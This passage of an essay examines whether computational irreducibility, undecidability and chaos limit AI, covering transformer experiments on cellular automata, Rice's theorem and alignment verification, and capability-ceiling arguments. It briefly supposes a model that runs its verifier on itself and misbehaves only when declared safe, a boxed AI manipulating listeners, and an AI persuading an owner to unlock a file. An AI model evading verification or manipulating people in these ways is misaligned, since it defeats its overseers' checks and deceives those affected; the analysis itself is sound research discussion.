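For the three-cell rules, a run counted as successful if the network gave the hidden entry the right colour at least 70 per cent of the time. Rounding hurts because it makes an error on a later row harder to trace back, during training, to the entry that caused it. The number of visible entries also matters, since all ten runs on the five-cell rule succeeded with 14 of the 32 entries hidden, and none did with 16 hidden.

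On Rule 150, the networks were almost always wrong about the missing entry until they got about 85 per cent of the other cells right, and then their accuracy on it rose sharply. This pattern suggests that their successes were not just lucky guesses, even though the entry is only one bit. The networks seem to have started with an answer based on similarity and switched when its consequences became visible.

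Gray found something similar with pairs of operations on whole numbers. Networks trained on 48 of 49 possible pairs got the missing pair right 42 per cent of the time on average, compared with 4 per cent for the best similarity-based method.

These results refute the claim that transformers can only interpolate between examples they have seen. Wolfram comes close to that claim when he describes the way networks extend a curve as "pattern matching". Gray says the experiments do not show how often large language models go beyond interpolation. The experiments also don't test irreducibility, because the networks predicted at most four rows ahead, and Rule 150 has a known shortcut that wasn't needed for the task.

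### Running the rule inside the network

Gray also proves that a transformer can run any three-cell rule with one layer per row. Trained transformers have needed more layers than that. Burtsev (2024), in *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, used rows of 20 cells and rules in which a cell's next colour depends on five old cells. There are about 4.3 billion such rules, and none of the test rules appeared in training. After seeing ten rows, a four-layer transformer correctly predicted 96 per cent of the cells in the next row. Its accuracy fell to 80 per cent when predicting two rows ahead, and below 75 per cent when predicting three or four rows ahead.

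Burtsev then gave the network the rule's table, so it did not have to learn the rule. It could now skip one row almost perfectly, but when it had to skip two or three, its accuracy was again about 75 per cent. Producing the rows one at a time worked better than skipping ahead, regardless of how the network had been trained.

Extra layers helped networks predict later rows. Networks that learned to predict several rows at once needed 2 layers for the first row, 4 for the second, 7 for the third and 10 for the fourth. We would expect a network to need two or three extra layers per row if it runs the rule internally and has found no shortcut, but four rows are too few to tell whether the growth would continue at that rate.

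*Beyond Memorization* (2025) describes similar experiments with a stricter score, which counts a prediction as correct only if the whole row is right. A four-layer transformer scored 95 per cent on the next row, 40 per cent on the second and less than 25 per cent on the third. Widening the network hardly helped, but adding layers improved the results a lot, although the gains levelled off after six layers. Letting the network repeat its layers allowed it to predict about one row further ahead, and training it to write out the intermediate rows gave nearly perfect results up to the fourth row.

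A network might also fail at longer horizons because it has too much to remember. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026) ruled out this explanation by keeping the amount to remember fixed at 96 cells. They showed a four-layer network four rows of 24 cells, clearing each row from its context before showing the next. The network then had to give the first cell of each row after *t* steps of Rule 110, in one pass per answer. Accuracy dropped rapidly as *t* increased. Letting the network go over each row several times before it was cleared improved the results, especially on problems that needed the most steps. Lee and colleagues caution that failing after a fixed amount of training does not show that the network could never learn the task.

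None of these failures is evidence of irreducibility. Running a rule for four steps on 20 cells takes only 80 table look-ups, and the networks improved when they had more layers, more passes or somewhere to write intermediate results.

### Language models and automata in words

*Beyond Memorization* also tests general-purpose language models, with the automaton disguised as a game. Friends sit round a table, and in each round every friend either raises a hand or doesn't, depending on what they and their neighbours did in the previous round. Given five rounds of a game with seven friends, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the next round correctly in about 72 per cent of games and the fourth round ahead in 69 per cent. Several smaller models did no better than a guess that the last round would repeat. In a harder version, with 20 friends and two neighbours on each side, no model reached 10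 per cent.

The paper concludes that language models largely fail at this task, but this is too harsh on Gemini in the easier game. Another language model extracted the final answers from the text and was right only about 80 per cent of the time, so even a perfect player would have scored about 80 per cent. Five rounds may also leave part of the rule unseen. If all eight combinations are equally common, at least one is missing from nearly a fifth of games. Gemini's score fell by only three points between predicting one round ahead and predicting four, so it had little trouble applying a rule once it had worked it out.

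*CellARC* (Lžičar, 2025) tested how well models infer a new rule from five examples. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 62 per cent of the cells right on rules similar to those in the benchmark's training set and 48 per cent on less similar ones. A transformer with only 10 million parameters, trained specifically for these puzzles, got 58 and 32 per cent. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. *TACIT Benchmark* (2026) is a cleaner test because it has separate puzzles for running a rule and learning one. In the first kind of puzzle, the model sees the rule and has to run it for up to 20 steps, and in the second it sees two states of the grid and has to work out the rule.

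Writing out the steps doesn't always help a language model. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) tests five models on problems that take 5 to 50 steps and don't involve automata. Accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra step, and forcing the models to write down the full state at every step made no difference. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 50 steps without a mistake 61 per cent of the time, but 500 steps less than 1 per cent of the time. Accuracy would fall in the same way on a process with a simple formula if the model worked through it step by step.

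### Automata as training material

A network may learn something useful from an automaton even if it cannot fully predict the automaton's behaviour. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained separate language models on different elementary rules, then tested them on reasoning problems and chess moves. Models trained on rules with more complex behaviour did better, although the most chaotic rules were often less useful.

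Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, applied this idea to ordinary language models. They trained the models on 164 million tokens of automaton patterns before training them on text. A different random neural network supplied the rule for each pattern, so the model had to infer a new rule every time. Models with 1.6 and 3 billion parameters had 4 to 6 per cent lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. Replacing the automaton patterns with ten times as much ordinary text helped less. The gains on reasoning tests were small. On school mathematics problems, for example, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent. Simpler automata prepared models best for computer code, and more complex ones for mathematics and web text.

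### What a fair test would need

A network's failure to skip steps is evidence of irreducibility only if other explanations have been tested. Four controls would cover most of them:

| Control | What it can reveal | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Add layers or passes | Whether the network had too few steps | Accuracy improved, up to a point |
| Let the network write the intermediate rows | Whether it can run the rule but not within one pass | Nearly perfect for small transformers |
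| Train the same network on an equally large rule with a known shortcut | Whether training can find shortcuts at all | Only easy comparisons |
| Predict further and further ahead | Whether the computation needed keeps pace with the number of steps | Two or three extra layers per row, up to four rows |

The epiplexity experiments compared Rule 30 with Rule 15, which is too simple for a fair comparison. Rule 150 is a better match for Rule 30 because its table is the same size and its patterns look random when it starts from a random state.

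Even then, the number of steps matters. After 32 steps of Rule 150, a cell's colour is the sum modulo 2 of its own starting colour and those of the cells 32 places to its left and right. On a ring of 64 cells, those two are the same cell, so they cancel and every cell returns to its starting colour. Skipping 32 steps should therefore be easy for a network.

After 31 steps, however, the colour depends on whether an odd number of 43 particular starting cells were black. The usual training methods are notoriously bad at learning odd-or-even relationships among so many cells, although simple algebra can recover this one from about a hundred examples. The same network would probably succeed at 32 steps and fail at 31. Irreducibility couldn't explain the failure, because the rule has a shortcut in both cases.

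Wolfram reports only the effect of longer training in his own experiment. If the network had to predict as many rows as it was given, the last row was 64 steps ahead. At three layers per step, roughly what Burtsev's transformers needed, the network's 59 layers would cover about 20 steps. A convolutional network may need fewer layers per step, since it combines neighbouring cells by design. But even at one layer per step, it would be five layers short unless some layers covered several steps at once. It could therefore have failed on the later rows of any complicated rule unless it learned a shortcut. Nobody checked whether this network could learn a shortcut for rules that have one.

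Wolfram's result supports his view slightly, because it is what we would expect from irreducibility, but we would also expect it if the network had too few layers. The network's success in the simple regions is stronger evidence for another of his claims, that AI can find pockets of reducibility without being told where they are.

If a single network reliably predicted Rule 30's centre column a million rows ahead, with far less computation than simulation and no stored answers, that would be strong evidence that the column is reducible. Repeated failures, even with every control in place, would show only that these networks, like mathematicians so far, had found no shortcut.

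If a network can predict the process once it has more layers, space to write out intermediate steps, or the ability to run a program, its earlier failure is not evidence of a limit on AI. The case for irreducibility is stronger if the network runs the rule without mistakes and can skip steps in comparable rules with known shortcuts, but still cannot skip steps in this one. If the process is irreducible, an AI system that needs the answer would have to do the whole computation.

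## Predicting a system that is itself a computer or an AI

A simulation of Rule 30 eventually reaches any given row, so we can always find out what a row contains by running the simulation long enough. Some questions about programs can't always be answered this way. One example is whether a program will ever stop if it tries the odd numbers in order until it finds one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors. If such a number exists, we can find out by running the program. If there isn't one, we won't learn that the program never stops, however long we run it.

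In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program eventually stops on that input. This result is known as the undecidability of the halting problem. Suppose there were a program H that could always do this from the program's text and the input.

1. Write a new program D, whose input is the text of some program.
2. D asks H whether that program stops when its input is its own text.
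3. If H answers "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs for ever", D stops.
4. Now run D on its own text. If H says that D stops, D runs for ever, and if H says that D runs for ever, D stops.

H is wrong about D in either case, so no such H exists. The proof gives one program that H gets wrong, but H could still be right about many others.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result from whether a program stops to every property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No program can decide, for every program, whether that program has such a property.

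Suppose a checker could always detect whether a program has the property "never prints the word *launch*". To find out whether a program M stops on some input, we write a second program that runs M on that input without printing anything, and then prints *launch*. The second program prints the word exactly when M stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem. For other properties, we replace the printing step with a program that differs on that property from a program that never outputs anything.

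Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out that the theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether its description has at most 100 states. It also doesn't apply to bounded running times, because running a program on a given input for a million steps shows whether it stops within that limit.

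*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI. The paper assumes a judge program that approves or rejects each output of an AI model. No verifier can tell, for every possible model, whether the judge would approve all of its outputs. A model could contain a copy of the verifier, run it on its own code, and misbehave only if the verifier declares it safe.

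### A machine that predicts itself

A machine that can only say yes or no cannot correctly answer the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" because either answer would be wrong. A faster machine would also fail, because the answer it gives is the same answer it has to predict.

In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) extends this to machines with a time limit. He considers "deciders" that must answer a yes-or-no question within *T* steps, where failing to answer counts as no. He uses the argument behind the time hierarchy theorem. If a general predictor could always work out a decider's answer within *T* steps, we could build a decider that predicts its own answer and then gives the opposite one. A general predictor must therefore sometimes take longer than the decider it is predicting.

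Lloyd concludes that predicting a decision takes at least as much effort as making it, but the proof shows only that a method for predicting all deciders will sometimes take more steps than the decider. Particular decisions may be predictable with less effort. For example, a friend may know what you will order before you open the menu. The proof also counts steps rather than seconds, so a faster computer running the same decision process can finish first.

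Self-reference doesn't always prevent prediction. Suppose a theme park announces a wait of *x* minutes for a ride, and visitors' reactions make the actual wait 45 − *x*/2 minutes. If the park announces 30 minutes, it will be right. The contrary decider is harder to predict because it has only two possible answers and always gives the one that wasn't predicted.

### Two devices that predict each other

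David Wolpert, who also proved the no-free-lunch theorem, found limits of this kind that don't depend on computers at all. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, starts with the set of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device is anything that has a setup *X* and gives a yes-or-no answer *Y*, both of which may differ from one history to another. The setup includes the question and whatever information or program the device uses. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a setup *x* such that

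in every history with *X* = *x*, the answer *Y* is "yes" exactly when Γ = γ

For example, a weather computer infers whether it will be cloudy at noon if one setup makes it answer "Will it be cloudy?" correctly in every possible history, and another setup does the same for "Will it be clear?" The definition also covers measuring instruments and memories.

No device can infer its own answer, for the same reason that the machine above couldn't. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, calls this the first "Laplace's demon" theorem. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore predict the whole future. Wolpert argues that even a deterministic universe could not contain a device that reliably predicted everything in it.

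The second theorem is that two devices can't infer each other if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. A grid shows why, with a row for each setup of one device, Bob, and a column for each setup of the other, Alice. Each square contains the answers that Bob and Alice give with those setups, and no square is empty because the setups are compatible. If Bob can infer Alice's answer, he has a setup that correctly answers "Is Alice saying yes?", so his answer equals hers everywhere in that row. If Alice can infer Bob's answer, she has a setup that correctly answers "Is Bob saying no?", so her answer is the opposite of his everywhere in that column. In the square where the row and column cross, the two answers would have to be both equal and opposite, which is impossible.

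The proof does not depend on how Bob and Alice arrive at their answers. It holds even if they have unlimited computing power and the universe is finite, with no chaos or quantum mechanics.

It does allow prediction in one direction, so Bob may be able to infer Alice. Among any number of devices with compatible setups, one may be able to infer all the others. Wolpert also considers devices that can force another device into any chosen setup and infer that device's answer. No two devices can control each other in this way, whether or not their setups are compatible.

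The theorems rule out a guarantee of correct answers to every question, but they allow very high accuracy. When Bob and Alice get the awkward pair of questions, exactly one of them is right, whatever they answer. On other questions about each other, and on all questions about the weather, both might be right every time. Wolpert acknowledges that the limits often don't matter, because people usually want to predict particular things.

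### Whether an agent can know its own horizon

By Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, any consistent system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer can list, leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor refute. One way to see why is to consider the halting problem, which no program can solve. If such a system could correctly settle every statement of the form "this program never stops", a computer could solve the halting problem by listing the system's proofs until it found one that settled the statement.

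Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines incompleteness with chaos to argue that an agent cannot work out how far ahead it can predict. The agent has a reasoning system of Gödel's kind, a predictor *P* with finite precision, and an internal model that partly describes both. Its environment follows a deterministic chaotic rule *F*. The agent's greatest prediction horizon is the longest time for which its error stays below a tolerance δ from every starting state:

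T = sup { *t* : d(F^τ(*x*), P^τ(*x*)) < δ for all *x* and all τ ≤ *t* }

Here d is the distance between the true and predicted states, and sup is the upper limit of the times that meet the condition. Ganguly claims that the reasoning system cannot compute T for arbitrary chaotic environments.

The paper gives only a sketch of a proof, and the main step is missing. To show that finding T is as hard as the halting problem, one would have to turn any program into a chaotic environment whose horizon reveals whether the program stops. Ganguly says the two problems are related but doesn't construct such an environment.

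Chaos seems to make the construction harder, because it guarantees that the prediction eventually fails. In the doubling map, for example, someone who knows 20 binary digits of the starting number and tolerates an error of one tenth has a horizon of 16 steps. If we treat 0 and 1 as the same point, so that 0.99 and 0.01 are close, the error can approach 0.0625 by step 16 and 0.125 by step 17. An agent could prove this with a little algebra.

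The use of Gödel's theorem has a similar problem. The argument concerns the statement that the error stays small forever, from every starting state. Ganguly's own formula for error growth implies that this statement is false in a chaotic system, and a single trajectory on which the prediction fails is enough to refute it.

If an agent's environment can contain any program, no general method can tell the agent whether a prediction will ever fail. Suppose a lamp turns on if a certain program halts, and the agent predicts that the lamp will stay off. The agent has no general way to find out whether that prediction will ever fail. This limit follows from the halting problem alone, without chaos or finite precision, and it doesn't prevent an agent from finding its prediction horizon in the particular environments it meets.

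### Wolfram on surprises

In Katherine Mangu-Ward's 2024 interview *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, Wolfram said that people can't predict everything a capable AI system will do. If they restrict it to behaviour they can predict, he said, "it can't do very much".

He gives a fuller argument in the July 2026 essay *Towards a Theory of Bugs*. If people could completely foresee what a program would do, they would have no reason to run it. A program worth running therefore does some things they can't foresee, and by the Principle of Computational Equivalence it will tend to do many. Training doesn't usually give a neural network a mechanism that people can understand, so in his view irreducible behaviour can always "spurt out".

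His examples are very small Turing machines, simple computers that read and write symbols on a tape. One with three internal states adds 1 correctly to every number up to 6, then turns 7 into 9. One with four states works up to 62, then turns 63 into 72. Another seems well behaved until it receives 42, when it uses more and more tape and never stops.

These machines show that a run of successful tests proves little. But Wolfram also shows that some machines have no such bugs. Exactly 17 two-state machines add 1 to every number. They fall into three classes, and he gives computer-generated proofs for all three. The proofs use mathematical induction, so each covers infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do.

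Wolfram nevertheless claims that a complete proof of correctness is "essentially incompatible" with a program doing anything "computationally significant". He does not distinguish between predicting a program's output and predicting a property of that output. For example, a calculator's designers can prove that it will add any two numbers correctly, and people still use it to find sums they don't know.

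One of Wolfram's own examples also counts against the claim. A cellular automaton meant to turn a block of *n* coloured cells into a block of 2*n* produces a complicated pattern along the way, inside which the cells follow Rule 122. Wolfram shows that the pattern can't spread past its boundary or die out by itself, so the boundary must keep moving inwards until the pattern is gone. The doubling therefore always works, although the steps look unpredictable. He accepts that a pocket of reducibility may contain exactly the property people want to guarantee.

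### Verifying particular programs

The standard reply to arguments from undecidability is that they concern all programs at once, while engineers need to verify particular ones. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could tell if a program stops on every possible input, using 2,328 programs from a software verification competition. OpenAI's GPT-5 had an F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and missed cases, of at least 0.97 out of 1 both for programs that always stop and for those that may not. But when it correctly said that a program could run for ever, it gave a valid proof only 41 per cent of the time. The test also favours programs whose behaviour someone can determine, since each comes with a known answer.

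Programmers can also choose a language in which every program stops, such as one that fixes how many times each loop repeats before the loop begins. Melo and colleagues point out that a neural network with a fixed number of layers always stops too. A verifier could therefore, in principle, check its output for every possible input, but there are far too many inputs to do this in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens.

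They suggest running the judge on each output instead, and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless default. The judge then approves everything the system produces, and nobody has to understand the network. An agent that calls the network in a loop might never stop, but a limit on the number of steps prevents this. The main difficulty is writing a judge that correctly recognizes harmful outputs.

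Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking one finite system isn't enough if an AI system can rewrite itself. No algorithm can decide, for every system, whether its next change will preserve a safety property. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only narrow systems, which no longer change what they compute, can have a lasting guarantee.

This conclusion applies a claim about systems in general to each individual system, as the argument about human behaviour did. Suppose a machine can run any program but deletes everything except digits from the output. It is a fully general computer, yet we can be certain that it will never print a letter. A designer could also build a system that changes its own code only when it has a proof, which a simple program can check, that the change is safe. Such a system would reject some safe changes because it couldn't prove them safe. Gumbau Mezquita counts designs of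 this kind as sacrifices.

seL4 is a well-known large verified system. It is an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that controls memory and decides which programs run. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code always do what a formal specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of low-level code were correct.

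The kernel can run programs whose behaviour nobody can predict, but a later proof shows that it prevents them from changing memory without permission. This is hard to reconcile with Wolfram's claim about significant programs, though he could reply that the kernel's own work is simple and any irreducible computation happens in the programs it runs.

Nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model. A programmer can state exactly which parts of memory a program may change, but defining a harmful answer formally is much harder. No method can certify every possible AI system, but showing that a particular system can't be certified requires evidence about that system and the property in question. Even if its makers prove that the system has that property, they should expect surprises in behavior the proof doesn't cover.

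## Deciding what a limit on prediction means for capability

A limit on what an AI system can predict limits what it can do only if the task depends on that prediction. For example, a forecaster who can't predict the weather more than two weeks ahead can still advise a farmer to insure the harvest. Any argument that infers a ceiling on AI from a limit on prediction therefore needs a premise about what the task requires, and that premise is usually the weakest part of the argument.

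### Chaos and the room above humans

People who expect very powerful AI usually assume that human abilities fall far short of the highest possible. Heninger questions this in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), using the same physics as in his pinball calculation. No intelligence can remove every small uncertainty from a starting state, and chaos magnifies whatever is left, so he concludes that "some particular abilities" have limits.

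The argument works well against stories like the one in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), in which people keep an AI system in a box and talk to it. The system says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice with the next person, starting a chain of events that the system planned but no human could follow. Such a plan requires a correct forecast of many people's exact reactions, and small errors would ruin it within a few steps.

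But few plans work like that. A reader who commented on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* pointed out that a sensible user would ask a question-answering AI for plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things, rather than ask it for those predictions. The reader also thought there was a lot of room above human ability even though nothing can be omniscient, and the two claims are compatible.

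*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) makes the much stronger claim that superintelligent machines might be only marginally more intelligent than people. It measures intelligence by how well an agent can predict the future and plan for it. In one example, a chaotic rule repeatedly squares a number and subtracts 1.9. Measuring the starting number a million times more accurately extends a useful forecast only from 49 steps to 74. In a three-body example, improving the accuracy from the width of an atom to the Planck length extends the forecast from 1,865 seconds to 10,394.

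The calculations agree with the horizon formula, but they measure how long someone can forecast a system without intervening in it. By that standard, an expert pinball player is hardly better than a beginner, since neither can predict the ball's path for many bounces.

### The brain as a system nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would run on a computer. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, the argument also depends on the premise that building general intelligence requires emulating the kind of system that produces it in humans.

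In a review of Landgrebe and Smith's book, Simon (2023) lists seven features that they attribute to such a system. These include chaos, a reliable energy source that keeps the system from settling into equilibrium, a changing boundary between the system and its surroundings, and a changing set of states the system can be in. Landgrebe and Smith hold that no model can adequately capture the whole of a system with all seven features.

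Chaos does support the weaker claim that nobody is likely to predict a particular person's thoughts next month from a brain scan, however good the scan is. But an artificial brain doesn't have to think the same thoughts as the original. A physics-based weather model diverges from the real weather after a few weeks but still produces storms and dry spells of the usual kinds. A brain model that diverged from its original could likewise go on thinking. A comment on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that a random number generator could replace any useful contribution chaos makes to the brain, because chaos has no other predictable benefits.

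The changing boundary is a better argument, because a model trained on a system's past can fail when the system changes. Simplified climate models have failed this way. But people also have to act in a changing world, and they manage without a complete model of it or of their own brains.

The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport argues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that Landgrebe and Smith show only a practical impossibility with current mathematics. He may concede too much, since he accepts that building intelligence requires modeling the brain. AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded shape without simulating how it folds, and developers train language models on text without a theory of the brain. Landgrebe and Smith would also need to show that every other route fails. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem has a similar gap, because it rules out a method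 that learns everything but not methods that learn only what people do.

### Elections and revolutions

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a narrower, more testable prediction in *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained human forecasters at predicting events such as elections, especially when the humans work in teams with simple software. They argue that many social events involve a lot of unavoidable randomness and that skilled people already predict them about as well as anyone can. This argument is part of their case for expecting AI to resemble electricity or the internet in its effects, rather than become a separate superintelligent species.

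The Brier score shows what would have to be true. Suppose that *p* is the best probability anyone could give an event from the available evidence, and a forecaster says *q*. The forecaster's expected score is

2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2(*q* − *p*)²

The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the forecaster's error. If *p* is 0.7, the best possible score is 0.42. A forecaster who says 0.6 scores 0.44 on average, so even a perfect forecaster would score less than 5 per cent better. If good human forecasters are usually this close, Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

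Nobody can observe *p*. A long record of forecasts can show that one forecaster beats another, but not that nobody could beat both. *p* also depends on the evidence. A system that reads every local newspaper in a country overnight has different evidence from a team that reads ten reports, so the best forecast available to it may be better.

Rare events are even harder to predict, and Prospect reports that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to remain bad at predicting surprises such as revolutions. Kapoor told the Carnegie Endowment that their interest in the subject grew out of his doctoral research, in which they found major errors in published work on predicting civil wars.

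Suppose that one of 200 countries has a revolution each year, and that an AI system flags 80 per cent of the countries that are about to have one and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. Such a system would be impressive, but it would flag about 11 countries a year, each with only about a 7 per cent chance of a revolution. An insurer with business in all 200 countries could make a lot of money from these warnings, because 7 per cent is about 15 times the usual rate, but an ambassador in a flagged country would still not know whether to leave.

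*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, counts their predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that evidence has refuted or soon will refute. If AI systems do come to beat the best human teams, there would still be a ceiling, but people would have been further from it than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

### Wolfram and Yudkowsky

In November 2024 the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk released a four-hour conversation between Wolfram and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. They turned to irreducibility and the limits of intelligence within the first ten minutes. New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024) recommends mainly the fourth hour, when the two finally engaged with each other on computation and risk. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*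 describes the first hour as frustrating because Wolfram kept going off on side issues.

Wolfram and Yudkowsky differ in their wider writings. Wolfram's premises imply that no mind can systematically predict natural processes faster than they unfold, and also that people can't foresee everything a capable AI system will do. Yudkowsky has long used chess to distinguish predicting an opponent's moves from predicting the result. You can't predict every move of a much stronger player, because then you could play as well as that player, but you can still predict that you will lose.

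The engine doesn't need to predict your moves either, because it looks for moves that leave it well placed against any good reply. In a simpler game, one player can guarantee a win this way. Two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The first player takes one, leaving 20. After that, whenever the opponent takes *k* stones, the first player takes 4 − *k*, so the pile shrinks to 16, 12, 8, 4 and 0. The first player beats all 243 possible sequences of opposing moves without predicting any of them.

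Irreducibility would limit AI in such a game only if winning required predicting the details. It can also make an AI system harder to control, since people may not foresee how the system will reach a result even when they can foresee the result.

### When a small advantage is enough

Some critics argue from complexity theory that each further gain in ability takes so much more computation that AI can't get far ahead of people. The best-known reply is *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. He objects that the argument relies on many questionable premises and ignores constant factors, extra resources and the large returns that small advantages can bring.

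Constant factors matter even for a process with no shortcut. If simulating Rule 30 to row *n* takes *n*² updates, a computer a million times faster gets a thousand times further down in the same time. Irreducibility applies equally to both computers, but the faster one can finish some predictions in time to use them when the slower one can't.

Humans face the same limits as AI, so a limit on AI doesn't by itself protect people from competition. Whether AI can do better than people depends on how far they are from the limit. Predictions of a fair coin leave no room for improvement. For predictions of the next place a student in Copenhagen would visit, the estimated limit was far above the accuracy of a simple method, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. This argument fails if people are already at the limit, or if a user needs an absolute standard of accuracy and gains nothing from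 predictions that are only better than a human's.

Small advantages can also add up. A system that calls even-money bets correctly 51 per cent of the time has little advantage on a single bet over a human who is right half the time. After 10,000 independent bets of £1 each, the system is £200 ahead on average and has about a 98 per cent chance of having made a profit, while the human is as likely to have lost money as to have made it.

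Small advantages add up in chess in the same way. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* reports an experiment with the chess engine Stockfish on 100 positions. Once the engine was examining about half a million positions before each move, doubling that number changed its choice only about 5 per cent of the time. The paper presents this as evidence of diminishing returns, but it also estimates that a player who finds a better move 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60 to 70 per cent of games. Over 40 moves, such a player has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one better move. The experiment also measured diminishing returns for only one way of playing chess. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second, because its network was better at judging which were worth examining.

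A system that is right 51 per cent of the time has little advantage over someone tossing a coin when everything depends on a single bet. Over repeated bets, it also has to survive its losses. If it stakes all its money every time, its chance of getting through ten bets is about one in 840, compared with one in 1,024 for the coin-tosser.

### Answers that are good enough

A delivery driver with 20 stops can choose among more than a billion billion round trips. Finding the shortest is NP-hard in general, but a method from 1962 finds it for 20 stops in roughly 400 million operations, which takes a laptop a few seconds. For larger problems, Nicos Christofides found a fast method in 1976 that guarantees a route at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest, as long as a detour is never shorter than the direct way. Other methods usually come within a few per cent of the shortest route. In 2006,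 researchers found the exact shortest route through 85,900 points, so people can solve some large cases of an NP-hard problem.

*10 quick takes about AGI* claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its results mostly concern fully general methods on ever larger problems. A commenter on *Complexity No Bar to AI* partly disagrees with Gwern, arguing that a problem's complexity is still a decent guide to its difficulty, especially when considering approximate answers to average cases.

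The commenter's standard is the better one. By that standard, planning delivery routes is easy but breaking a good cipher is hard, because almost every key is hard to find and a nearly correct key is useless. To read an encrypted file, an AI system would do better to look for a copy of the key or persuade the owner to open the file.

### Steering what one can't predict

Heninger's pinball essay notes that players often try to keep the ball out of the places where its motion is chaotic. A commenter replied that control usually works this way, and that it is foolish to get into situations that take genius to get out of. Similarly, engineers build a bridge to withstand any gust of wind that is likely to hit it, without forecasting each one.

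The doubling map shows how much prediction and control can differ. If it starts at exactly 1/3, it alternates between 1/3 and 2/3 forever. Someone who measures the starting value to within 0.001 and does not intervene will be unable to predict the value after about nine steps, because by then the error has grown to about 0.5.

A controller with no better instruments than the person who lost track after nine steps can keep the system on its intended path indefinitely, if it can measure the value and nudge it back at every step. Each measurement is accurate to within 0.001, so each correction leaves an error of at most 0.001, which doubles to 0.002 before the next measurement. The nudges never have to be larger than 0.003.

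Chaos even reduces the effort needed to steer a system, since a small push can have a large effect. In the 1980s NASA sent a spacecraft to a comet with very little fuel by using the sensitivity of its motion to small pushes under the gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun.

Control fails if the corrections come too late. If the controller could act only once every nine steps, the error would reach a half between corrections, leaving no basis for choosing which way to push. Control also fails if the agent has only one chance to act, which is why chaos defeats the AI system in the box that relies on a single remark. A system that can talk to people every day, see how they react and try again is in the same position as the first controller. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do, but argues that it wouldn't prevent one from outsmarting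 humanity. Steering makes that plausible, but other people may be steering too, and a system would need more than small nudges to overcome their efforts.

An agent can also simplify a problem by finding the few rules that matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small games whose rules players have to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. The games' designers had made sure there were rules to find. The same ability would help little with a process whose rule is already known and whose only difficulty is the number of steps.

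### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics became an unplanned test of predictions that AI would stall. Early in 2026, the Fields medalist Martin Hairer said he believed mathematics was "quite 'safe'" from AI. *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* quotes him saying he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) recalls telling audiences as late as January that AI had not had a substantial impact on mathematics.

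These views went out of date within months. A project called First Proof gives AI systems unpublished research problems, and expert mathematicians grade the answers. According to the Hindustan Times article *As AI cracks hard Math, how will my son’s generation thrive?*, the best systems could solve a few of the problems in February, about two-thirds by June, and nine in ten by October.

Benchmark results changed just as fast. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the models of the time would solve less than 70 per cent of FrontierMath, its set of hard problems, however many attempts they had. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model scored 98 per cent on Tier 4, the hardest part. Epoch's estimate may have been right about the models it covered. When one model's results level off after many attempts,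 that is a limit of that model, and the next one may solve the remaining problems easily.

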